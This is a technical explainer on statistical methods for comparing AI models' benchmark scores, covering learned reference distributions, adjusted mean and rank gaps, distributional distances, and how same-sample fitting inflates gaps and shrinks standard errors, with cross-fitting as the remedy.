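# Cross-fitting and learned reference distributions in comparisons of AI benchmark scores

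## Why comparing AI models can require a learned reference distribution

Evaluators usually compare AI models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of items, which are questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring each answer. The score is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and sometimes a fraction, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The evaluator averages each model's scores and subtracts one average from the other. This works when both averages come from the same items. When they don't, the evaluator has to estimate what the second model (the reference) would have scored on items like those the first one answered, using only the scores that the reference did get.

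The reference distribution is the distribution of the reference AI model's scores on items of a given kind. A reference fit is an estimate of that distribution learned from data. In cross-fitting, the evaluator learns the fit on part of the data and applies it only to the rest, rotating the parts so that no score is compared with an estimate it helped to shape. Cross-fitting is only worth using when a comparison needs a learned reference, and many comparisons don't.

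### Items as a sample from a population

The questions in a benchmark matter mainly as a sample of the questions its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from an infinite, unseen super-population. The score on item $i$ is then $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the AI model's expected score on that item and $\epsilon_i$ is the random deviation from that expectation in this one answer. The goal is to estimate the mean of $x$ over the whole super-population.

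An average score therefore varies with both the answers a model happens to give and the items that happen to be drawn. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a small example of variation from the items. Out of 100 true-or-false items, one AI model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and both would give exactly the same answers every time. The draw of items alone gives such a count a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

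Treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population is optional. Wang's exception is a driving test with a published list of questions, where only performance on that list matters. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, names the two targets separately: benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is accuracy across the wider universe of similar items. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

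The population of problems also changes over time, so a gap between models on last year's items, strictly speaking, applies only to last year's population. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests how well results on one month's problems predict results on a later month's, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. The average error was about 8 percentage points for adjacent months and about 19 for months a year apart.

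Draws of items differ largely in their mix of item covariates, the known features of an item such as its subject, its difficulty rating or the time a human needs for it. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) records each problem's release date and sorts the problems into easy, medium and hard. If nobody has rated the items, the evaluator can construct a rating. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compares four AI models and, when analyzing one, rates each item by how many of the other three got it right. Difficulty labels made with humans in mind can be a poor guide to difficulty for AI models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and the difficulty for 22 AI models.

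### Two equal AI models, twenty points apart

Suppose AI models A and B each solve 80% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. Each answered 400 items, but 75% of A's items were hard, compared with 25% of B's.

| AI model | Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 120 of 300 | 200 of 400 = 50% |
| B | 240 of 300 | 40 of 100 | 280 of 400 = 70% |

B leads by 20 points, and the usual error analysis would give the evaluator no reason to doubt that lead. The standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points by Miller's formula for two separate samples, so the lead is nearly six standard errors. Using ten times as many items would shrink the standard error without changing the 20-point lead.

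With B as the reference, we can calculate what B would have scored on A's mix of items. Because each item is scored right or wrong, the reference distribution is given by B's accuracy at each difficulty, which is 80% on easy items and 40% on hard ones. Weighting these by A's mix gives $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.50$, the same as A's score, so the gap at equal difficulty is zero.

Economists have long made this calculation with wages. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, ask what wages women would have earned, given their own characteristics, under the pay schedule that men faced. Carried over to benchmarks, their formula is

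$$F_{B \text{ on } A\text{'s items}}(y) = \int F_B(y \mid x)\, dG_A(x).$$

Here $F_B(y \mid x)$ is the share of B's scores at or below $y$ on items with covariates $x$, and $G_A$ is the distribution of covariates among A's items. The raw gap, A minus B, is −20 points and is the sum of two differences. The first is between A and B on A's mix of items, which is 50 − 50 = 0. The second is between B on A's mix and B on its own mix, which is 50 − 70 = −20. Economists call the second difference a composition effect, and in this example it accounts for the entire gap.

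The formula works only if B has answered items of every kind that A has. If B had answered no hard items, the evaluator would have to make an assumption about how scores fall with difficulty, no matter how much data there was on easy items. The formula also treats items with the same difficulty label as equally difficult. If A's hard items were harder than B's, a label with two values would not capture the difference, and the estimated gap of zero would be wrong.

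The example is also simpler than it could be, because the two AI models tie at both levels and so tie on every mix of items. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) reports a benchmark on which one AI model does better than another on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones. Then which model scores higher overall can depend on the mix of items.

### Where the need arises

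AI models are often scored on different subsets of a benchmark's items. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe the LiveCodeBench results as a table of 72 AI models by 1,055 problems with only 88.8% of the cells filled, because the older AI models ran on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. The missing entries are not random, since newer AI models tend to be more capable. The method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) deliberately picks items to suit each AI model. Raw percentages are then not comparable, so the method reports an estimated ability instead.

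Some differences between the subsets of items used to score models are too small to need a statistical correction. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real code repositories, provides an example, although OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, GPT-5's reported score is based on 477 of the items, Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489, and Epoch's own results on 484. Dropping the 16 items that Epoch leaves out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it changes GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The possible effect is small enough here that fitting a reference distribution would add more error than it removed.

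Human baselines are a more serious case. On ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles, an early estimate based on 40 of the training tasks put human accuracy at 83.8%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) then tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks and found accuracy of 76.2% on the training tasks but 64.2% on the harder evaluation tasks. Comparing an AI's score on the evaluation tasks with the old figure would have overstated human accuracy by almost 20 points. One of the AI systems that *H-ARC* lists for comparison had run on only 150 of the 400 evaluation tasks, so the AI score can also come from a different set of tasks.

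Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and judged existing methods not rigorous or well documented enough to measure performance differences robustly. A learned reference can correct for a difference in items but not for a bad choice of people, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that claims about "human level" depend heavily on both the items and the people. Some human baselines are also missing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 148 of 169 tasks have baselines from human attempts, and the other 21 have researchers' estimates. Baselines from older AI models can be missing too, when a developer has retired a model and nobody can run it on the new items.

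A related need arises when grading is expensive. An evaluator may have expert grades, or gold labels, for a few hundred items and automatic grades for thousands. The evaluator can learn to predict the gold label from the automatic grade, average the predictions over the unlabeled items, and then add the average error (gold label minus prediction) on the labeled ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes this estimator, which stays unbiased even when the predictions are biased. Its basic form uses a prediction rule that comes from outside the labeled sample. Learning the rule from those same labels reintroduces the problem that cross-fitting addresses.

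In the remaining case, an evaluator asks how high a score ranks among the reference's scores on comparable items, rather than how many points A is ahead. The conditional rank is the share of the reference distribution, at the item's covariates, that lies below the score, counting ties as half. With the numbers above, solving a hard item has rank $0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80$, and solving an easy one has rank $0.20 + 0.80/2 = 0.60$. MLE-bench grades AI agents against human performance on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and a popular contest has enough entrants to compute a rank directly from the results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has only two human attempts per task, so an AI score can fall below both, between them or above both. A finer rank requires pooling similar tasks, which means learning a reference distribution, even if everyone attempted the same tasks.

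### When the same items settle it

If AI models A and B answered the same items and the question is about mean scores, no learned reference is necessary. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each item and averages the differences. Because the items are the same for both models, the comparison doesn't need to adjust for difficulty, subject or any unrecorded feature of the items. Replacing B's actual score on an item with a prediction would only discard information.

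Pairing also reduces noise. The variance of the difference, before dividing by the number of items, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B),$$

and the last term helps whenever the two AI models find the same items hard. If both sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference in half. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 items, Wang calculates that a gap has to reach about 12 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages over repeated answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two AI models.

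All of this requires the score on each item, which developers often leave out of their reports. Without these scores, the evaluator still gets the right difference in means, but the error bar is wider than necessary. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish item-level scores by default, and offers a repository of more than 10.7 million responses.

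Two other situations don't require a reference distribution. If each AI model answered its own random subset of one benchmark, the mixes of items differ only by chance, which the ordinary unpaired standard error already accounts for. If the subsets overlap, the evaluator can compare the models on the shared items alone. For example, an old and a new AI model on LiveCodeBench have 713 or 880 problems in common, depending on which earlier set the old one ran on. A paired comparison on those problems may well be better than an adjusted comparison on all 1,055, at least if a conclusion about the older problems is enough.

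Good test design can remove the need for a learned reference distribution. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving humans the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) divides a new set of puzzles into public, semi-private and private parts whose average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point. This balances the parts for humans but may not balance them for AI models, since difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI were only loosely related in NIST's data.

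### Fitting the reference distribution

The simplest way to fit a reference distribution is to group the items by covariates and tabulate how often the reference AI model got each score in each group. The easy-and-hard example required only such a table. Each group must have enough items for a precise estimate. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, developers had estimated that 196 items would take under 15 minutes to fix and 45 would take over an hour. The standard error of a success rate can be as high as 3.6 percentage points with 196 right-or-wrong scores and 7.5 with 45. The items come from 12 code repositories, so grouping them by repository as well would leave fewer than four of the longest items per group on average.

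A logistic curve needs less data because only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, have to be estimated. It describes the chance of success as $1/(1+e^{-(a+bx)})$, an S-shaped function of a numerical covariate $x$ such as a difficulty rating or, in work on long tasks, the time a human needs. A curve through 80% at "easy" and 40% at "hard" passes through about 62% halfway between, even if the reference never answered an item of medium difficulty. The curve can therefore fill gaps in the data, but its estimates are misleading if the true relationship has a different shape. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the closely related Rasch curve, in which success depends on an AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty.

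Scores with more than two values require estimating a whole distribution at each $x$. One way to do this is to run a separate yes-or-no regression for each threshold. If a task has four tests, one regression estimates the chance of passing none, the next estimates the chance of passing at most one, and so on. This method, which Chernozhukov and his coauthors call distribution regression, lets a covariate matter a lot at the bottom of the scale and little at the top. Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, show the difference on counts of doctor visits. Poisson regression, a standard method that fits a single formula, clearly underestimated both the share of people with no visits and the share with very many.

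The most flexible learners, such as random forests and neural networks, impose no particular shape and can combine dozens of covariates. They are also the most prone to overfitting. A reference fit overfits when it captures chance variation in its own data along with the pattern that would recur in new data. Tables with few items per cell also overfit. In a cell of four hard items, an AI model with a true success rate of 40% fails all four about 13% of the time, and the table then records a rate of zero.

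The reference distribution is what statisticians call a nuisance function, something the evaluator must estimate in order to estimate the quantity of interest, which here is the gap. Its errors matter because they affect the estimate of the gap. The evaluator divides the data into non-overlapping parts called folds, for instance five folds of 80 items each, so that each fit excludes the scores it will later help to judge.

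A bad fit can reduce coverage or power. Coverage is how often a confidence interval contains the true value over repeated samples. A 95% interval that contains it only 80% of the time is too narrow or in the wrong place. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap that exists. In Miller's example, where the paired differences have a variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 items, even with no reference to learn. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predicted labels as if they were gold-standard labels overestimate their power and plan samples that are too small.

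## What the gap between two models can mean

A reference fit describes a whole distribution of scores, but an evaluator usually wants to report the gap between two AI models as a single number. The evaluator can calculate that number in several ways, and the choice can change which model is ahead.

A is the AI model under evaluation and R is the reference. An item has covariates $X$, and A's score on it is $Y_A$. R's scores on items with covariates $x$ have mean $\mu_R(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R(x)$, and $F_R(y \mid x)$ is, as before, the share of them at or below $y$. $E$ denotes an average over a population of items, which the evaluator has to name. Here it is the population that A's items came from. The definitions use the true reference distribution, which in practice the evaluator replaces with the reference fit.

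### Points and units of spread

The adjusted mean gap is

$$\Delta = E[\,Y_A - \mu_R(X)\,].$$

This is how many more points per item A earns than R would on items of the same kinds. It was zero for the two AI models that looked 20 points apart.

Points are hard to compare across benchmarks. Half a point means one thing on a ten-point rubric and another when the score is the share of tests passed. The evaluator can instead measure the gap in units of the reference's spread:

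$$E\!\left[\frac{Y_A - \mu_R(X)}{\sigma_R(X)}\right].$$

On right-or-wrong items that R solves with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A 10-point lead is 0.20 standard deviations if R solves half the items and 0.33 if R solves 90% of them. Items that R almost always solves therefore count for more, and the ratio is undefined where R's score never varies. Dividing $\Delta$ by one overall standard deviation avoids most of these problems, but that standard deviation also includes differences in difficulty between items. The two methods generally give different results, so a report should specify which one it uses.

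### Conditional ranks

The evaluator can use the conditional rank of A's score instead of subtracting a mean. This idea comes from research on how income persists between generations. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues, 2024) ranks parents and children among people with the same covariates, then measures how closely the two ranks are related.

They illustrate the difference with heights. Suppose Dutch fathers average 180 cm and Irish fathers 168 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm in both countries. An Irish father of 168 cm has a conditional rank of 0.5, since half of Irish fathers are shorter. His rank is only about 0.25 in a pool with equal numbers of Dutch and Irish fathers. The pooled rank mostly reflects his country, much as a raw benchmark score can mostly reflect how hard the items were.

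Chernozhukov and colleagues rank each person within the distribution that the person came from, so the average conditional rank is 0.5 at every value of the covariates. For a comparison of AI models, the evaluator places A's score in R's distribution instead. Writing $F_R^-(y \mid x)$ for the share of R's scores strictly below $y$, the conditional rank and the rank gap are

$$U = \tfrac12\left[F_R(Y_A \mid X) + F_R^-(Y_A \mid X)\right], \qquad \text{rank gap} = E[U] - \tfrac12 .$$

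The average $E[U]$ is also the probability that A's score beats a randomly drawn R score from items with the same covariates, counting a tie as half a win. According to *Rank-based estimators of global treatment effects for cluster randomized trials* (2024), this quantity has had over a dozen names, including win probability and the area under the ROC curve. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, $E[U]$ equals $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\delta$ is the gap in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A lead of one standard deviation then gives an average rank of 0.76, or a rank gap of 0.26.

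Ranks depend only on the order of the scores. If a benchmark's makers cut the credit for a half-finished task from 0.5 to 0.25, the mean gap can change sign, but the rank gap stays the same as long as the order of outcomes does. The outcomes don't have to be numbers. *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds*, on heart-disease trials, needs only a rule that declares a win, a loss or a tie for every pair of outcomes. An evaluator of coding agents could use such a rule to rank deleting the user's files as worse than failing the task.

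### Why a tie counts as half

Ties are very common on items scored right or wrong, so it matters how we count them. Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2023), in *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions*, define the rank as $\omega F + (1-\omega)F^-$, where the researcher picks $\omega$ between 0 and 1. In their example of ten values, the four highest are equal. These four values have rank 0.7 if ties get the smallest possible rank ($\omega = 0$), 1 if they get the largest ($\omega = 1$), and 0.85 at the midpoint.

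Each $\omega$ defines a different quantity, so more data will not make the answers agree. Wang, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression via Deep Conditional Transformation Models*, extended the definition to conditional ranks and tried 101 values of $\omega$ on simulated scores with a few ordered levels. The choice of $\omega$ sometimes reversed the conclusion, so they recommend fixing $\omega$ in advance and reporting it.

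Chetverikov and Wilhelm could not think of a substantive reason to prefer one value of $\omega$ in their setting. A reason when comparing AI models is that two identical models should have a gap of zero. Suppose A and R both solve 40% of hard items. If ties get the largest rank, a failure ranks 0.6 and a success ranks 1, so A's average rank is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.76$, and A appears to be well ahead of R even though they perform equally well. Giving ties the smallest rank yields 0.24, and counting ties as half yields exactly 0.5. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) states the general result that, with ties counted as half, the average rank of a variable within its own distribution is one half, however many ties there are.

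### Right-or-wrong items

Now suppose A solves items of some kind with probability $q$ and R solves them with probability $p$. A share $1-p$ of R's scores are failures, so

- a failure by A has rank $(1-p)/2$
- a success by A has rank $(1-p) + p/2$, which is exactly one half higher.

A's average rank is therefore $(1-p)/2 + q/2$, and subtracting one half leaves

$$\text{rank gap} = \frac{q-p}{2}.$$

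If A solves 50% and R solves 40%, the mean gap is 0.10 and the rank gap is 0.05. We can check this against the net benefit, which *Predicting Win‐Loss Probabilities for Composite Time‐to‐Event Outcomes* defines as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. With $q = 0.5$ for A and $p = 0.4$ for R, the net benefit is $q(1-p) - p(1-q) = q - p = 0.10$, which is twice the rank gap, as it should be.

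The same relation holds on each item, where the rank minus one half equals $(Y_A - p)/2$. The rank gap's standard error is therefore half the mean gap's, and a test of whether the gap is zero gives the same result with ranks as with points. This remains true when $p$ varies with the covariates. On a benchmark with only right-or-wrong items, the rank gap adds no information beyond the mean gap.

### Where ranks and means disagree

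With graded scores, the mean gap and the rank gap can have opposite signs. Suppose A always scores 0.5, while R scores 0.4 on 80% of items and 1.0 on the rest. R's mean is 0.52, so A is behind by 0.02. But A's score is higher than 80% of R's scores, which gives a rank gap of +0.30. R is the better choice for someone who wants the most total credit, while A is better for someone who wants the better answer on a typical item.

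The rank gap also isn't the share of items on which A beats R. Take three items with the same recorded covariates:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| R's score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A beats R on two of the three items. If we instead compare each of A's scores with each of R's, A wins only three of the nine comparisons, and the rank gap is $1/3 - 1/2$, or about −0.17. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Hand's paradox. *Who's Winning?* (2026) explains that clinical trials generally can't estimate the same-patient comparison, because nobody observes one patient under both treatments. An evaluator can often run both AI models on the same item, and should then compare them item by item if that is the comparison they want. A learned reference distribution can only compare A's score on an item with R's scores on similar items. This gets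 closer to the same-item comparison as the covariates get more informative. If the covariates distinguished all three items here, the rank gap would be about +0.17.

### Differences at each threshold

An average hides how often an AI model reaches any particular level. For each threshold $y$, the evaluator can compare the shares of scores at or below it:

$$D(y) = P(Y_A \le y) - E[F_R(y \mid X)].$$

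The second term is the distribution of scores R would have on A's items, as in the wage calculation. A negative $D(y)$ means that A gets more scores above $y$ than R would. For scores between 0 and 1, the adjusted mean gap is minus the signed area under $D$. The mean gap can therefore be zero even when $D$ is far from zero at many thresholds, because positive and negative areas cancel.

Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui (2024), in *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, estimate this difference with learned conditional distributions and cross-fitting. They point out that it is well defined for discrete, continuous and mixed outcomes. So is the difference in the share of scores within an interval, such as 0.5 to 0.8. A difference in medians or other quantiles is suitable only for continuous outcomes. For example, if items are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and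 A solves 51% of them while R solves 49%, A's median score is 1 and R's is 0, so a 2-percentage-point lead becomes the largest possible difference in medians.

These differences are most useful when scores have many levels or the evaluator runs each item several times. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark on operating particle-physics software, reports running its full suite five times on ten deployed AI models. The standard deviation of a model's average score between runs was only about 0.013, but individual tasks could flip between pass and fail without changing that average much. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends taking 4, 8 or 16 samples per item and publishing measures of spread alongside the score.

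### Distances

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether two AI models behave differently at all, whichever one is better. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write $f_A(y \mid x)$ and $f_R(y \mid x)$ for the probabilities that A and R get score $y$ on an item with covariates $x$. The divergence is

$$E\!\left[\sum_y f_A(y \mid X)\,\log\frac{f_A(y \mid X)}{f_R(y \mid X)}\right].$$

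It is zero when the two distributions are equal, positive otherwise, and infinite if A ever gets a score that R never gets. This happens easily when the fit uses only a few items, because a rare score may not have come up yet. The usual remedy is to add a small made-up count to every possible outcome. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this in a related task, identifying which AI model wrote a set of one-word answers. With 40 questions asked once each, the method identifies the right model about 92% of the time. Added counts of 0.01 and 0.1 work equally well, while a count of 1 lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. No answer in this task is better than another, so the comparison does not rank the models.

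Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which AI model produced a score. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) first weights one sample so that both have the same mix of covariates. The best possible classifier is then right with probability $(1 + TV)/2$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Its accuracy ranges from 50% when the distributions are equal to 100% when they don't overlap.

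Distances don't cancel across items the way signed gaps can. Suppose R solves 80% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, A solves 90% and 30%, and the two groups are the same size. The adjusted mean gap is zero, because A's lead on easy items offsets its deficit on hard ones. The total variation distance is 0.10 in both groups, so the best classifier is right 55% of the time.

Equality at every value of the covariates is hard to test. Lee and colleagues prove that, with continuous covariates and scores, any test that limits false alarms to 5% for all distributions has at most 5% power against every alternative. The evaluator therefore has to assume something more, for instance that score distributions change smoothly with the time a human needs.

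### A steady AI model and an all-or-nothing one

Suppose every item is a programming task with four tests. A passes two tests on every item, so it scores 0.5. R passes all four on half of the items and none on the others, so it also averages 0.5.

| Measure | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted mean gap | 0 | Who earns more credit per item? |
| Gap in units of R's spread | 0 | How large is that difference relative to R's usual variation? |
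| Rank gap | 0 | Who would win more matchups on similar items? |
| $D(0.25)$ | −0.5 | Who more often passes at least half the tests? (A) |
| $D(0.75)$ | +0.5 | Who more often passes every test? (R) |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 100% | Can the scores be told apart? |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | How surprising are A's scores under R's distribution? |

The rank gap is zero because A's score of 0.5 is above half of R's scores and below the other half. *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* gives the general rule that equal distributions imply a win probability of one half, but the converse does not hold. If A were the reference, the mean gap and the rank gap would still be zero, but the gap in units of spread would be undefined because A's scores have no spread.

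For software that is useless unless every test passes, R is the better choice, because A never delivers a working program. The three zeros in the table are correct, but they would mislead a buyer who needs such software. Reporting standard deviations alongside the means would reveal the difference here, but not in every case. For example, *A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data* (Dahal and Chattopadhyay, 2026) constructs a flat distribution and a bell-shaped one with the same means, variances and covariances. The paper's measure of how typical each value is gives 1 for the flat distribution and about 0.71 for the bell-shaped one.

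A single run per item can't show whether R succeeds on a random half of its attempts, in which case trying again would help, or always solves one half of the items and never the other, perhaps because the two halves use different programming languages. Repeated runs can separate these explanations. If language explains the split, recording it as a covariate would show A half a point behind R on one group of items and half a point ahead on the other, although the overall mean gap would still be zero.

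### Which way the errors go

The same learned conditional distributions can produce either a signed gap or a distance. Dahal and Chattopadhyay compute both, subtracting two averages to get the signed gap and averaging absolute differences to get the distance. They warn that a positive signed gap doesn't by itself show superiority, since synthetic data that overuses the most common values can score above real data.

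An estimated signed gap can be too high or too low. If the reference fit puts R's mean 3 points too low, for example, A's estimated lead is 3 points too high. Errors of opposite sign on different items can cancel. An estimated distance, however, tends to be too large because chance differences in both directions add to it.

*The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of one-word answers by AI models, compared answers from July with those from September and October. They differed by an average of 0.031 bits in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two random halves of the same runs differed by 0.028 bits, so nearly all of the apparent change in behavior over time also appeared in a random split.

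The upward tendency depends on how the evaluator estimates the distance. A classifier tested only on new scores has an expected accuracy of 50% when the distributions are equal, so its measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance. A poor classifier tested this way will understate a real difference. If the evaluator tests the classifier on the scores it learned from, its accuracy will usually be above 50% even for two identical AI models.

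## How an overfitted reference distribution inflates the gap

A reference fit can mislead in the same way as a classifier tested on its own training scores. Same-sample fitting means estimating the reference fit on some scores and then applying it to those same scores. It can distort a comparison by three routes:

- **Asymmetry:** R's scores fall too close to the fitted distribution, so any other AI model looks unusual beside them.
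- **False certainty:** R's residuals (its scores minus their fitted means) are too small, and so are the standard errors that the evaluator computes from them.
- **Lost correction:** when R's residuals are close to zero, the evaluator can no longer use them to correct a bias in the fit.

An overfitted reference distribution is a flaw in the evaluator's statistics. It can produce a false gap even when every score is sound, and the evaluator can often fix it without collecting new data. Two other problems make the scores themselves misleading. An AI model overfits to a benchmark when its developers tune it on that benchmark until its scores there stop predicting its scores elsewhere. Leakage happens when test items end up in an AI model's training data. Dividing the scores into folds can't fix either of these problems.

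### Identical AI models that look different

Suppose AI models A and R answered the same 500 items. Each score is the sum of a term that depends on the item's covariates and normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The covariate term is the same for both models, and the noise in A's scores is independent of the noise in R's. The two models therefore have the same score distribution, as if A were a second run of R.

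The evaluator fits R's scores by least squares with $p = 100$ coefficients. That sounds like a lot, but a table of 12 code repositories by eight types of task already has 96 cells. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of R's scores, and the weight on the item's own score averages $p/n = 100/500 = 0.2$. If luck adds 10 points to R's score on an item, the fitted value for that item rises by about 2 points. This brings the fitted value closer to R's lucky score, but A had no such luck on that item, so for A the 2 points are simply an error. The mean squared residuals are, in expectation,

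$$\text{R: } \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right) = 0.8\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{A: } \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right) = 1.2\,\sigma^2 .$$

When a reference distribution with 100 parameters is fitted to R's scores on 500 items, A's expected squared error is 1.5 times R's, although the AI models are identical. The ratio is $(n+p)/(n-p)$, where $n$ is the number of items and $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. With the same 100 parameters, it would be 3 with 200 items and about 1.04 with 5,000.

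The same error appears in the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the fit gives to a score. If the evaluator knows $\sigma^2$, R's average log score exceeds A's by $(1.2 - 0.8)/2 = 0.2$ nats (natural-log units) per item, which is again $p/n$. The true gap is zero, but the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.05, so the evaluator would nearly always call the difference significant. If the evaluator instead estimates the variance from R's residuals, the fit is also too narrow, and the false gap grows to about 0.25 nats.

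Overfitting also distorts counts of unusual scores. About 5% of each AI model's scores should fall outside the central 95% of the reference distribution, but with this fit, about 2.8% of R's scores and 7.4% of A's do.

Independent noise produces the largest false gap of any likely case. Items usually have unrecorded features that make them harder for both AI models. If these features give the noise in the two sets of scores a correlation of 0.5, the false gap halves to 0.1 nats. The false gap disappears if A and R always get identical scores.

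A's mean squared residual also depends on whether A answered the same items as R. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes a fit's error on new responses at the old covariate values from its error on entirely new draws. The figure of 1.2 is for the old covariate values. If A had answered 500 new items from the same population, its mean squared residual would be about $1.25\,\sigma^2$, assuming normally distributed covariates. Using different items for A therefore doesn't remove the asymmetry, because R's residuals still come from the items used in the fit.

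### The same error in brain scans

Medical researchers have encountered this problem when they use healthy people to define what is normal and then compare patients with those same people. *Potholes and molehills* (2014), a study of concussion by Watts and colleagues, examines a method that counts "potholes", clusters of points in a brain scan where a measure of white matter is far below normal. According to Health Imaging's *Potholes in the imaging road*, the 20 patients averaged 102.5 potholes each in the standard analysis and the 16 controls averaged 50.6, a significant difference.

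The controls had an advantage because their own scans helped set the mean and standard deviation at every point. When 16 people define both, algebra shows that none of them can be more than 3.75 standard deviations from the mean, a limit that doesn't apply to patients. Watts and colleagues found that the bias could cut the false positive rate among controls by at least 30%, as Health Imaging reports, and they warned that published results on the method's diagnostic value may be too optimistic.

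Researchers can check whether overfitting has inflated a gap. In *Bipolar patients display stoichiometric imbalance of gene expression in post-mortem brain samples*, the researchers fitted random subsets of the controls to avoid inflating the patients' residuals. They then fitted the patients instead. If the fitting had caused the original result, the controls should now have looked abnormal, but the patients still did. The researchers also split the controls in two, fitted one half, and found no significant difference between the halves.

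An evaluator can do the same with AI models. In the 500-item example, fitting the reference to A's scores instead would make R look unusual by the same factor of 1.5, which would reveal the error. A second run of R on the same items would also look 1.5 times as far from "R's distribution" as the first run did.

### Standard errors that are too small

Suppose the evaluator in the 500-item example wants an error bar for R's average score on those items. Computing it from residuals with a variance of $0.8\,\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ makes the standard error about 11% too small, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 92% of the time. With 400 coefficients instead of 100, coverage would fall to about 62%. An old remedy for least squares is to divide the sum of squared residuals by $n - p$ instead of $n$, but a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees,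 has no simple count of coefficients to subtract.

Karim and Fu (2026), in *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*, measured how bad this can get. They simulated 2,500 studies of a treatment, each with 3,000 patients, and estimated the treatment's average effect using two nuisance functions. The first, the expected outcome for a patient with given characteristics, corresponds to the reference fit in a benchmark comparison. The second, the patient's chance of getting the treatment, corresponds to the chance that an item of a given kind is one of A's rather than R's. An evaluator needs this chance to reweight R's residuals to A's mix of items.

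With simple learners, such as logistic regression, it hardly mattered whether Karim and Fu held data out. The confidence intervals from all the estimators that used the full sample contained the true value about 93% or 94% of the time. The results were very different when Karim and Fu used a single random forest for both functions. AIPW and TMLE in the table are standard estimators that correct the fit in different ways.

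| Functions fitted on the same patients | Coverage of 95% intervals | Error in the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with AIPW | 48% | 52% too small |
| Both, with TMLE | 38% | 62% too small |
| Chance of treatment only, with TMLE | 12% | 61% too small |
| Neither (four estimators) | 91% to 100% | 9% to 125% too large |

Small standard errors explain only part of this. If the estimates had been centered on the truth, a standard error about 60% too small would still have given coverage of around 55%. The estimates must therefore have been biased as well, most of all where only the outcome function was out-of-fold. Estimating just one nuisance function out-of-fold was the worst option in this simulation, and Karim and Fu did not isolate the reason. They also deliberately used a forest as the only learner, so the figures describe an extreme case, not flexible methods in general.

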